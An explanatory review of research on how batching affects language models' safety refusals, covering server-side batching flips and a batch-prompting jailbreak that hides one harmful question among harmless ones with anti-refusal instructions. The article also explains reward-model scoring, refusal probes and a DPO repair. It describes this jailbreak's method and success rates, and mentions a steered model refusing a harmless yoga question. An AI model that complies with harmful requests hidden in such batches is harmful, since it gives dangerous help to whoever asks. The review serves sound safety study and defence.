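Many large models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate sub-networks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. This design can add to the effect of batching in two ways.

The router also chooses experts by comparing scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, with different weights. That could change the final logits by much more than a rounding error in the last digit.

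Other requests could also change an answer if the software limits how many tokens each expert accepts at once. If other requests have filled an expert, the software might skip that expert for a token or send the token elsewhere. The answer to one request would then depend on what the other requests contained, as well as on how many there were. Batch-invariant kernels would not remove this dependence, since they only fix the order of sums.

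Current open-source servers can evidently avoid both problems. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a mixture-of-experts model, though SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support such models. A thousand copies of one prompt would tend to crowd the same experts, so a limit on tokens per expert should have made some of those answers differ. vLLM's list of verified models now includes several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. These results apply when the batch-invariant mode is on. In the normal mode, rounding can still change the router's choice. A closed commercial service may also use different software with its own limits.

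## How often does server-side batching change a refusal, and in which direction?

In Kadadekar's experiments on small models, server-side batching changed the safety label of fewer than 1 response in 100 on average, and many of the apparent changes were scoring errors. The changes had no consistent direction. For the same three models, they were more often towards compliance in two experiments and more often towards refusal in another.

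Kadadekar, an independent researcher, is the sole author of the paper, which a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2026. The paper combines four studies, labelled A to D. Three longer reports, self-published with no individual author named, give further details. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) covers Study A, and Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) and *Technical Report 143* (2026) cover Studies B and C respectively. The reports' figures match the paper's, so they describe the same experiments and do not confirm them independently.

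### What the studies compared

Each study gave a model the same prompt alone and in a batch, with greedy decoding, and compared the labels of the two responses. Studies A and B used batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In most runs, the software sent the requests at the same moment so that the server would process them together. As a check, it also sent some prompts as a list in a single call, which made batching depend less on timing. For more than 99 per cent of prompts, the two methods agreed on whether the label had flipped.

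Studies B and C used 468 safety prompts per model: 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions that test for social bias, and 50 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last two groups, which make up more than half of the set, have little to do with refusing harmful requests. Kadadekar counts a safety flip if a model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly when the question is sent alone but wrongly in a batch, although the model may not have refused either time.

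As a control, the studies also included multiple-choice questions on school and general knowledge (485 per model in Study B). If batching changes those answers as often as it changes safety labels, the likely cause is general instability rather than a weakness specific to refusals.

### How often labels changed

Study A covered three models with between 1 and 3 billion weights and produced 31,410 scored responses. Safety labels flipped in 0.51 per cent of comparisons, and capability labels, which came from multiple-choice questions, flipped in 0.14 per cent. The manual review accepted only 17 of 63 candidate flips, which reduced the estimated overall rate to about 0.16 per cent, close to the rate for capability. Even if all those flips were towards unsafe answers, the gap between solo and batched results would be 0.16 percentage points, less than the full point that a single answer counts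 for on JailbreakBench's list of 100 requests.

One scoring error occurred because the automatic rule searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed refusals with a curly one. It produced five false flips, all from one AdvBench prompt. According to *Technical Report 138 v2*, 44 flips remained after the correction. Twelve were on jailbreak prompts, 32 on questions about bias or truthfulness, and none on AdvBench's plainly harmful requests.

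In the same report's main test, the overall rate of compliance with harmful prompts rose from 36.5 per cent when the prompts were run alone to 36.8 per cent in batches. In the check with lists of prompts, the rate fell from 25.7 to 25.4 per cent.

A smaller repeat of Study A found higher flip rates, 1.68 per cent for safety and 0.42 per cent for capability. However, the researchers chose its 187 prompts per model because these had flipped before or had scores near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The result shows that flips are more common on borderline prompts, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur on an ordinary set of prompts.

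Study B tested 18 models and produced 127,224 records. The difference between safety and capability disappeared in the pooled rates, which cover 15 of the models. In these, 0.75 per cent of safety labels flipped, compared with 0.80 per cent of capability labels, a ratio of 0.94. Rates for individual models ranged from zero for TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat to 2.39 per cent for phi-2. These figures come from automatic scoring without manual review. If scoring errors were as common as in Study A, the average safety flip rate would fall from 0.75 to about 0.2 per cent.

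A model that rarely refuses can have a low flip rate even if its refusals are unstable, because it has few refusals that could flip. SmolLM2-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, but it produced only 25 refusals across all its safety tests, compared with 1,356 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Across the 15 models, those whose wording changed more often also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a label cannot change unless the text does. It is still useful, because an operator can count changed responses without a judge. In the seven models that the lab tested first, about 12 per cent of responses changed, but only about 0.5 per cent changed label. The share of changed responses was almost the same at every batch size from 2 to 32.

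A model's refusal rate in single-prompt tests had almost no correlation with its flip rate (0.028). Kadadekar also did not detect a difference in flip rate between four ways of training a model to follow instructions and refuse, but with only 15 models he could have missed a moderate one.

The type of prompt mattered more. Among the first seven models, Banterhearts Research Lab found flips in 2.7 per cent of comparisons on TruthfulQA, 0.8 per cent on jailbreak prompts and 0.3 per cent on AdvBench. TruthfulQA accounted for 50 of the 468 safety prompts but nearly half of the safety flips. The average rate therefore combines many truthfulness errors with fewer changed refusals.

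The three models left out of the pooled rates are the largest in the studies, with 7.2 to 14.8 billion weights. They had 20 flips with a clear direction in about 7,000 comparisons, or 0.28 per cent. The first seven models, none with more than 4 billion weights, had 97 such flips in about 16,400 comparisons, or 0.59 per cent. Larger models may flip less often, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are small compared with leading commercial models.

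Batching also had a much smaller effect than extreme compression of the model's weights. Operators often store weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the repeat of Study A, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 80 per cent of 55 harmful prompts with 8-bit weights, 76 per cent with 4-bit weights and 20 per cent with 2-bit weights. Kadadekar recommends checking compression before batching. The case for that order is weaker at 4 bits, where Qwen lost only two refusals and one of the other two models gained some.

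### Whose requests share the batch

An attacker might try to weaken a shared server's refusals to other customers by flooding it with harmful requests. Study C tested this with the three models from Study A. The software sent each safety prompt alone and then in a batch with seven others, which were harmless requests, jailbreak prompts, a mixture of the two, or requests that models usually refuse.

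The other prompts in the batch had little effect on refusal rates, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate fell from 77.2 per cent when prompts were run alone to 76.2 per cent when batched with jailbreak prompts. When each prompt was batched with seven harmless requests, eight responses flipped to unsafe and one to safe. With seven jailbreak prompts, nine flipped to unsafe and one to safe. This fits the mechanism, since the model processes each prompt without using the text of the others.

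Study C could not rule out a small effect, because it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 4.7 percentage points and would often have missed a change of one or two. Banterhearts Research Lab also could confirm for only 2,466 of 11,151 cases (22.1 per cent) that the intended requests had shared a batch. The rest may have run alone or in smaller batches.

In the worst case, if every unconfirmed request had run alone, the measured effect would be only 22.1 per cent of the true one. The study could then reliably detect only a true effect of about 21 points or more (4.7/0.221). Many unconfirmed requests may well have shared a batch, however. Study A's smaller test of neighbours, with 107 safety prompts per model, also found no significant effect.

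### The same flips on another machine

Study D took 55 candidate flips from Study A and reran their prompts on an H100, a processor common in data centres. In vLLM's normal mode, batching changed the wording of 25 responses and the label of 22. In batch-invariant mode, which keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, batching didn't change the wording or label of any response.

The prompts, models and machine were the same in both modes, which is good evidence that the order of additions caused these flips. The experiment does not show how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose prompts that had flipped before. He also used only three small models and one version of vLLM.

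Individual flips in the experiment also depended on the machine. Of the 55 earlier flips, 33 did not recur on the H100. Of the 22 that did, 15 went in the same direction and 7 reversed. A reversed flip means that the model's response to the prompt when run alone also changed between machines, so the result of a solo test depends partly on the hardware.

### Which way the flips went

The last column of the table gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each flip were independent and equally likely to go either way.

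| Test | Unsafe flips | Safe flips | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, three small models | 26 | 18 | 0.29 |
| Study B, first seven models | 28 | 69 | 0.00004 |
| Study B, eight further models | 48 | 75 | 0.02 |
| Study B, three larger models | 5 | 15 | 0.04 |
| Study C, harmless, jailbreak and mixed neighbours | 28 | 3 | 0.000005 |
| Study C, neighbours that models usually refuse | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

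Chance could easily explain the split in Study A. On jailbreak prompts alone, 8 flips were toward unsafe responses and 4 toward safe ones, which is even weaker evidence of a consistent direction. The counts also come from automatic labels, and Kadadekar does not report the direction of the 17 flips he accepted after reading the responses.

Study B recorded 81 unsafe flips and 159 safe ones, including those from the three larger models. This split is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because the flips were not independent. The lab tested each prompt at five batch sizes, so one borderline prompt could add five flips, as the AdvBench prompt with the curly apostrophe did in Study A. If every prompt that flipped had done so five times, the 240 flips would represent only 48 prompts, and the probability of such an uneven split by chance would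 be about 0.03.

Study C has a similar problem, because the lab compared every kind of batch with the same solo run. If a model barely refuses a prompt when it runs alone, several kinds of batch may each change the refusal to compliance, and that one prompt then counts as several unsafe flips. The 28 unsafe and 3 safe flips could therefore come from as few as a dozen prompts. With only ten unsafe flips and one safe flip, the probability of getting at least that large an imbalance by chance would be about 0.01. The lab also added the test of direction after seeing the data. In an earlier version of the report, since withdrawn, it had presented the study as finding no effect and had not mentioned the imbalance.

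Chance is thus a poor explanation for the imbalances in Studies B and C, which point in opposite directions. Differences between the models do not explain the disagreement either, because the three models in Studies A and C were also among the first seven in Study B, where they had 7 unsafe flips and 36 safe ones.

Banterhearts Research Lab suspects that the difference between Studies A and B came from the graphics processor, the random seed or both. The processor seems more likely, since greedy decoding makes no random choices and many flips in Study D disappeared or reversed on new hardware. On any one machine, rounding may push a few borderline prompts the same way each time. That would produce a lopsided count even if batching had no general tendency to weaken or strengthen refusals.

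The lab has also proposed explanations based on safety training. For Study B, it suggested that a model trained for safety falls back on refusal when uncertain. For Study C, it suggested that safety training leaves many weak refusals that a small disturbance can turn into compliance. Both are possible, but the lab proposed them after seeing opposite results, and neither explains why the same models behaved differently in the two studies.

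### From flips to a net change

How far a single-prompt test misstates the refusal rate under batching depends on how many responses are refusals, how many are compliant, and how easily each kind flips. For simplicity, assume that every response is either a refusal or compliant. Let *r* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when each runs alone. Let *a* be the chance that batching turns a refusal into compliance, and *b* the chance that it turns compliance into a refusal.

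Out of all requests, a share *r*·*a* changes from refusal to compliance. The model complies with a share 1 − *r* when tested alone, so a share (1 − *r*)·*b* changes the other way. The net change in compliance is

*r*·*a* − (1 − *r*)·*b*

Suppose a model receives 100,000 harmful requests and refuses 98 per cent of them (*r* = 0.98). If batching flips 0.2 per cent of refusals (*a*) and 5 per cent of compliant answers (*b*), then 196 of the 98,000 refusals become compliant and 100 of the 2,000 compliant answers become refusals. Compliance rises by 96 requests, from 2 per cent to 2.096 per cent, even though a compliant answer is 25 times as likely to flip as a refusal. The two effects would cancel out if *b* were 49 times *a*, or 9.8 per cent.

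This is because the model already refuses 98% of the prompts when tested alone. Batching could lower compliance by at most 2 percentage points, but could in principle raise it by 98. If a model refuses every prompt when tested alone, batching can't lower its compliance, so the solo test either measures its safety in batches correctly or overestimates it.

The formula also changes how to read Study B's result. In the main test of the first seven models, about 65 per cent of responses were labelled safe, and the other 35 per cent can stand in for compliance. In 16,380 comparisons, 28 responses flipped from safe to unsafe and 69 from unsafe to safe, so *a* was about 0.26 per cent and *b* about 1.2 per cent. On this measure, compliance fell by a net 0.25 percentage points, a slight gain in safety.

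With the same values of *a* and *b*, a model that refused 98 per cent of requests would have a net change of +0.23 points. The sign changes at a refusal rate of about 82 per cent. Study B found more safe flips than unsafe ones, but this does not mean that batching would make a model that refuses nearly all requests safer.

A strongly trained model would probably have a lower *a*, because more of its refusals would have a wide logit gap between refusing and complying. If *a* were 0.02 per cent and *b* stayed at 1.2 per cent, the net change in compliance at a refusal rate of 98 per cent would be practically zero, at −0.004 points. An evaluator has to measure both values on the model being tested. The solo-batch gap may also be smaller than the net change in compliance, since some compliant responses contain nothing harmful.

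### Compared with random sampling

Kadadekar used greedy decoding so that any difference between the two responses had to come from the serving conditions. Banterhearts Research Lab expects random token sampling, in services that use it, to outweigh the effect of batching, but it did not measure this.

A simple calculation supports that expectation. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal token leads by a logit gap of *g*. With random sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, the chance of compliance is

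1 / (1 + e^*g*)

With sampling, a gap of 1 gives a 26.9 per cent chance of compliance when the model runs alone. If batching narrows the gap by 0.05, the chance rises to 27.9 per cent, which is about one more compliance in every 100 samples. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal in both cases. For a gap of 5, the same narrowing raises the chance of compliance from 0.67 per cent to 0.70 per cent.

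Many services use a lower temperature, which makes the most probable token even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 1 is equivalent to a gap of 2, so the chance of compliance is 11.9 per cent when the prompt is run alone and 13.0 per cent in the batch. Random sampling still affects the outcome far more than batching does in this example. Real responses are more complicated, because a model can begin to comply and then refuse, or the reverse.

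Random sampling also makes individual flips hard to interpret. Suppose each of 1,000 harmful requests has a 2 per cent chance of compliance. Two solo runs would each contain about 20 compliant answers, but mostly to different requests, so about 39 labels would differ between the runs. By comparison, Study A's corrected rate of 0.16 per cent is fewer than two flips per 1,000. A tester who compared one solo run with one batched run would see dozens of flips and could wrongly attribute them to batching.

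Sampling noise affects prompts run alone and prompts run in batches equally, so it does not by itself create a difference in their average rates of harmful answers. A test that runs prompts one at a time with greedy decoding can still misrepresent a service that uses sampling, because it records a refusal whenever refusal is the more likely outcome, even if the service would sometimes answer. This error would remain if the service stopped batching.

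### Whether rare flips matter at scale

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, which gives the 100,000 harmful requests in the worked example. Server-side batching would then add a net 96 compliant answers per day, or about 35,000 per year. This rate looks negligible in a benchmark, but it would matter in practice if even a few of those answers helped someone do serious harm.

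Kadadekar makes the related argument that a refusal test should be judged by more than how much its average changes, because some requests ought to be refused every time. For those requests, changes toward refusal do little to offset changes toward compliance, since an extra refusal to one person does not undo dangerous help given to another.

On the other side of the argument, the same model already complies with 2,000 requests per day when it runs alone, and batching raises that number by less than 5 per cent. Reducing the solo compliance rate from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent would remove slightly more compliant answers than batching adds. The corrected results of Study A also suggest that the flips occur mainly on ambiguous prompts, not on the most plainly harmful requests.

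Batching does not appear to give an attacker much control. Study B included four types of jailbreak prompt, and larger batches did not make any of them noticeably more effective. An attacker cannot easily choose the batch size on a busy server or predict whether the model will refuse a borderline request. On a service with random sampling, resending the same request would probably help an attacker more than trying to exploit batching.

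Operators could remove these flips with batch-invariant kernels, but Banterhearts Research Lab considers the loss of speed too great for most applications. It still recommends checking the production set-up when a service handles ambiguous requests and safety is critical.

A small net effect matters over many requests only if it exists and its direction is known. With *a* at 0.2 per cent and *b* at 5 per cent, batching adds 96 compliant answers per 100,000 harmful requests. With *a* at 0.02 per cent and *b* at 1.2 per cent, it removes about four from the same number. Kadadekar's studies do not show which case is closer to a large commercial model, and he says that very large models, systems that spread one model across several processors, and random decoding all need separate tests.

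## How much does refusal weaken when several questions share one prompt, and why?

Batch prompting has produced much larger gaps than server-side batching. Kim and colleagues gave six models harmful questions alone and then in prompts that also contained harmless questions. On JailbreakBench, harmful-answer rates rose from 0–2 per cent to 52–82 per cent. But the batch prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusal, and the researchers report no test of batches without those instructions, so the rate for ordinary batch prompting is unknown.

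### Harmful-answer rates in six models

Three of the models have publicly available weights and between 8 and 14 billion parameters. The other three are commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, each batch prompt held 12 questions, one of them harmful, and the models used greedy decoding and their default system prompts.

| Model | JailbreakBench, solo | JailbreakBench, batched | StrongREJECT, solo | StrongREJECT, batched |
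|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 55% | 0.6% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 65% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2% | 82% | 0.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 52% | 0.3% | 40.6% |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0% | 66% | 0.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 53% | 0.6% | 59.1% |

On StrongREJECT's list of 313 requests, GPT-5.3-Chat gave 1 harmful answer when each request was sent alone and 127 when several shared a prompt. Sampling error cannot explain differences this large. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 55 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, and the smallest gap in the table is 40 points. The commercial models ran on shared servers, so server-side batching may also have affected some answers, but in Kadadekar's experiments it changed fewer than 1 label in 100 on average.

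Mistakes by the judges are also too rare to explain the result. The three judges were guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. They saw each response with the original harmful question rather than the whole batch prompt, so that the unusual format would not confuse them. Kim and colleagues compared the judges' majority vote with the judgments of GPT-5.3-Chat, and the two agreed on 94 per cent of responses. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 responses, in which the vote labelled 65 harmful and GPT-5.3-Chat disagreed with 2 of those 65 labels. The check has a weakness, because its reference was one of the six language models under test rather than a group of people. Even so, errors at that rate would lower a figure of 55 per cent by only one or two percentage points.

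The rate of harmful answers in a batch depends on which benchmark the requests come from. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 16 points higher on StrongREJECT than on JailbreakBench, while GPT-5.3-Chat's was 11 points lower. The rate also depends on how many of the questions are harmful. When three of the 12 questions were harmful instead of one, GPT-5.3-Chat's rate on JailbreakBench fell from 52 per cent to zero, and Llama's fell from 55 per cent to 32. An evaluator who put a dozen harmful requests from a benchmark into one prompt could therefore see almost no harmful answers and wrongly conclude that batch prompting was safe.

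In deployment, harmful questions would mostly be batched with harmless ones. Suppose one question in a thousand is harmful and the software combines 12 questions at random into each prompt. The chance that a harmful question shares its prompt with at least one other harmful question is then 1 − 0.999¹¹, or about 1.1 per cent.

Accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.3-Chat solved 97.2 per cent of school maths problems when given 12 per prompt and 96.6 per cent when given one at a time. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for Phi-4-14B and by 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

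Kim and colleagues tested the commercial models on 11 April 2026 and reported their findings to the three companies. All three have since released newer models, but no comparable results appear to have been published for them. The figures describe the versions available in April, and the companies may have reduced the weakness since then.

### The missing cell

The instructions in the batch prompts make it hard to say how much of the rise came from batching. To test whether the instructions alone could explain it, Kim and colleagues gave four of the models the same instructions with only one question. Harmful-answer rates on JailbreakBench were 3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 per cent for each of Phi-4-14B, GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude-4.6-Sonnet. The table shows the range across these four models.

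| | One question in the prompt | 12 questions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions against refusing | 0–2% | **No data** |
| Instructions that discourage refusal | 1–3% | 52–66% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the batch structure is the main cause, because the instructions had almost no effect when the prompt held one question. The bottom row supports part of this. With the same instructions, adding harmless questions raised the rate by 51 to 65 points, so most of the harmful answers required the batch.

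The same reasoning could point to the instructions if the rate for the untested condition, a batch without the instructions, turned out to be low. GPT-5.3-Chat's rate was 0 per cent with neither instructions nor a batch, 1 per cent with instructions alone, and 52 per cent with both. If its rate with a batch alone were 50 per cent, the instructions would add only 2 points in a batch, and ordinary batch prompting would be almost as dangerous as the version that Kim and colleagues tested. If that rate were 1 per cent, the instructions would add 51 points in a batch, as much as the batch adds when the instructions are present. Neither would then have much effect without the other, so it would make no sense to call either of them the main cause.

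Kim and colleagues defend the instructions by noting that several of the published attacks they compared against contain similar ones. This makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but it does not help an operator such as the museum, whose software would have no reason to discourage refusals.

The museum's template could also make a model slightly less likely to refuse, even if its writer was thinking only of the software. The software needs an answer in every numbered slot to split the response and send each answer to the right visitor, so the template may tell the model to answer all the questions in a fixed format. The top row of the table therefore covers a range of ordinary templates, whose harmful-answer rates may differ.

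The experiment also differs from the museum's service in who wrote the prompt. Kim and colleagues assume a single malicious user who puts a harmful question and several harmless ones into one message. They classify this as a jailbreak, and its 62 per cent average across the six models on JailbreakBench was higher than the average for any of the seven published attacks they tried. This is good evidence that a person who wants a harmful answer can get one this way, but whether visitors' questions would weaken refusals when software combines them depends mostly on the empty cell.

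Even a small effect from ordinary batch prompting could matter. In the worked example for server-side batching, 100,000 harmful requests produced a net 96 additional compliant answers. If ordinary batch prompting raised the harmful-answer rate by 1 percentage point, the same number of requests would produce 1,000 additional harmful answers.

### Other tests of mixed prompts

Yue and Yao come closest to testing refusals in ordinary batches. They studied how text in one question can change the answers to others, and one variation included an instruction to add an offensive statement to the answers. Their prompts contained five questions plus worked examples or a document, and nothing in the shared part discouraged refusal.

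Under these conditions, six of the seven models obeyed the offensive instruction in 10 to 31 per cent of cases. When the inserted instruction was less obviously harmful, such as a request to add a web link, the same models obeyed it most of the time. The seventh model, DeepSeek-R1, added the offensive text in 95 per cent of cases and never refused. Yue and Yao accessed the model through a cloud service and suspect that the service's content filter may not have been working properly.

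These figures suggest that models still refuse many harmful requests in an ordinary batch. They don't show how much batching weakens refusal, because Yue and Yao did not measure how often each model would write the offensive text when asked for it alone. A model that obeyed in 20 per cent of batches might have obeyed just as often when asked alone, in which case batching would have had no effect. Writing an insult is also a milder harm than many on JailbreakBench's list.

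Researchers have produced training prompts that combine harmless and harmful aims, but they have not made the comparison needed here. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to merge pairs of requests into single prompts. They kept a merged prompt only if the model under training gave both safe and unsafe responses to it. This gives the model a contrast to learn from, but it removes every prompt that the model always handled safely, so a harmful-answer rate calculated from the remaining prompts would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

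*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) measures compliance with 1,404 harmful requests after the model has read worked examples, some harmful and some harmless, all with compliant answers. The model can copy the behaviour in those examples, whereas the questions in a batch prompt are unanswered and give it no such behaviour to copy. Kim and colleagues tested whether copying could explain their result by giving Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 worked examples with harmful answers. The harmful-answer rate on JailbreakBench was zero.

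Length is another possible explanation, since a prompt with 12 questions is longer than a prompt with one. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites earlier findings that long harmless text alone can weaken safety behaviour. It also found that a written safety instruction lost its effect as more text from books separated it from a jailbreak prompt. Such studies can use very long prompts. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for AI agents and found a marked decline in performance from around 100,000 tokens.

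The batch prompts for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 906 tokens, less than a hundredth of that. Kim and colleagues also lengthened Qwen-3-8B's batch prompts from 936 to 4,000 tokens with irrelevant text while keeping the number of questions at 12. The harmful-answer rate fell from 82 to 79 per cent. If length were the cause, the rate should have risen, so the cause must be the presence of several questions, the instructions, or the combination.

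### How reward models score a batched response

One of the two causes that Kim and colleagues propose is how developers train models to refuse. Developers often use a reward model, a separate program that scores responses to prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model gives safe and harmful responses to a batch nearly the same score, training will teach the language model little about how to respond to batches.

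A model given a batch with one harmful question can refuse everything, answer everything, or, ideally, refuse only the harmful question. Kim and colleagues wrote responses of each type and scored them with four publicly available reward models. As they added harmless questions, the ideal response's lead over answering everything kept shrinking. Beyond a certain number of questions, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything.

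A made-up scoring rule illustrates why this could happen. Suppose a response earns 1 point for each harmless question it answers, loses 4 points for answering the harmful one, and earns nothing for a refusal. Its score is the average over all the questions.

| Response | Score with 2 questions | Score with 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the harmful question | 0.5 | 0.9 |
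| Answer everything | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The ideal response scores 2 points higher than answering everything when there are two questions, but 0.4 points higher when there are ten, because the average spreads the same penalty for the harmful answer over more questions. Answering everything also overtakes refusing everything, because a complete refusal now turns away nine people with harmless questions instead of one.

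The size of the lead matters because of how preference training commonly interprets scores. According to the standard formula, which Huang and colleagues also use, the probability that a person prefers the better of two responses is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ*R*))

where Δ*R* is the difference between their scores. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent, and a lead of 0.4 to about 60 per cent, not much better than a coin toss.

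Reward models might also score batches badly just because the format is unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues argue against this by keeping the format fixed and changing the content. When a batch contained two harmful questions instead of one, safe responses outscored unsafe ones by a wider margin, and the models under test gave fewer harmful answers. The scores therefore depend on the harmful content and not only on the format.

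The reward gap shrinks and the harmful-answer rate rises as questions are added, but no one changed the gap alone to test whether it causes the rise. The four reward models are also substitutes, because the developers of the six tested models have not released the ones they used in training.

Another difficulty with the explanation is that a reward model influences training only through the prompts that developers include. If they trained their models almost entirely on single questions, the reward gap on batches, however small, had little chance to affect the models' behaviour. A simpler explanation would then be that the models learned to refuse single questions and this training did not fully carry over to an unfamiliar format. Kim and colleagues recognise this alternative and tried to separate the two with their training experiments.

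### The refusal signal fades

The other proposed cause involves the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that every layer produces at each token. The model chooses the first token of its response using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it. If refusal depends on this state, a weak sign of harm there could lead to a harmful answer even when the model has detected the harmful question earlier.

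To see where recognition fails, Kim and colleagues trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to estimate from a hidden state the probability that the text is harmful. One probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the harmful question, and the other uses the hidden state at the last token of the whole prompt. Both were trained on the same set of 520 harmful and 520 harmless single prompts, with a fifth held out for testing, and both classified at least 99.5 per cent of the test prompts correctly.

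In batch prompts, the probe at the harmful question gave an average probability of 0.907. The probe at the end of the prompt gave the following values.

| Questions in the prompt | Probability of harm at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 0.422 |
| 8 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.171 |

So the model's hidden states at the harmful question still clearly encode that it is harmful, but much less of that information reaches the end of the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) helps explain this difference by measuring harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow it, and treating them as two separate signals. A model could therefore encode a question as harmful without refusing it.

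The low final value of 0.171 may be reasonable given what the probe learned, which was to classify prompts that were either harmful or harmless as a whole. A prompt with nine maths problems and one harmful question is mostly harmless. For safety, though, a model has to treat the harmful question as if it were asked alone. Something similar seems to happen in guard models. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that they miss more unsafe text when it is diluted with harmless text.

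Kim and colleagues also measured the refusal signal itself. Their method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which identified a pattern in hidden states that is associated with refusing. Mathematically, the pattern is a direction, *r*, and the similarity between it and a hidden state *h* is

cos(*h*, *r*) = (*h* · *r*) / (|*h*| |*r*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. As Kim and colleagues added questions, the similarity at the last token of the prompt fell towards the value for harmless prompts.

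In the 2024 work on the refusal direction, researchers added the direction to the hidden states of models processing 100 harmless instructions, which induced refusals. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. This is strong evidence that the direction can cause refusals, at least when the prompt contains one request.

Kim and colleagues report only that the signal was weaker in batch prompts. They did not test the explanation directly by adding the signal back to see whether refusals returned. *Constitutional adapters* includes a similar experiment in a related setting. Changing the hidden states at every token to favour refusal kept protecting models from a jailbreak prompt as the preceding text grew longer, while a written safety instruction in the prompt did not. The same method might work for batch prompts, although that jailbreak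 was not a list of questions.

Two further observations fit the idea that the model recognises the harmful question and still answers it. The model's attention layers gave more weight to the harmful question in batches that led to a harmful answer than in batches that did not, so inattention to the question does not explain the failures. When Kim and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen-3-8B, the harmful-answer rate fell from 82 to 65 per cent. In one example, the reasoning text labelled the question unsafe and raised the option of refusing, but the final response still contained a harmful answer.

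A written chain of reasoning does not reliably show what caused a response, so this example is weaker evidence than the probes. It does suggest that extra reasoning alone does not fix the problem in this model.

### Repair by training

Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B with a little extra training. They built 500 batch prompts, each with four harmless questions and one harmful question from a collection that did not overlap with the two test lists. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the ideal response, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour a safe response over an unsafe one to the same prompt.

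The table gives harmful-answer rates for prompts with 12 questions. The rates before training are lower than those in the main test because they are averages over several arrangements of the questions.

| Model and list | Before | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 41.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 29.8% | 0.6% |
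| Phi-4-14B, JailbreakBench | 28.3% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B, StrongREJECT | 34.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

Preference training almost eliminated harmful answers, even though the models were trained on batches of five questions and tested on batches of 12. For Llama-3.1-8B, it also reduced the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench to zero when the batches included kinds of harmless questions that had not appeared in training.

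The repair had little effect on maths. Llama's accuracy on single problems fell from 83.3 to 81.7 per cent, but rose from 76.4 to 78.7 per cent in batches of 12. Phi's fell from 94.9 to 94.5 per cent on single problems and from 94.3 to 92.5 per cent in batches. The models had clearly not learned to refuse every batch. The maths problems did not test whether the models had become too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to store bleach safely.

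The difference between the two methods may come from how they treat the harmless part of a response. Supervised training adjusts the model to make every token of the ideal response more likely. If the refusal takes 20 tokens and each of the four harmless answers takes 100, the refusal makes up less than 5 per cent of the text the model learns from.

DPO instead works with a margin, *m*. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, it is

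*m* = *β* × (rise in the log-probability of the safe response − rise in the log-probability of the unsafe response)

where both rises are relative to the model before training, and *β* is a setting that limits how far the model drifts. The quantity that training reduces is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)))

This quantity is 0.69 at the start, when *m* is 0, and about 0.05 when *m* reaches 3. If the safe and unsafe responses contain the same answers to the harmless questions, changes in the probability of those answers affect both terms and mostly cancel. Training then concentrates on the harmful question, where the two responses differ.

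Kim and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the real cause is a weakened preference for safe responses. They argue that if the models had failed only because batches were unfamiliar, supervised training on batches should have been enough to fix the problem. It was not, but preference training was.

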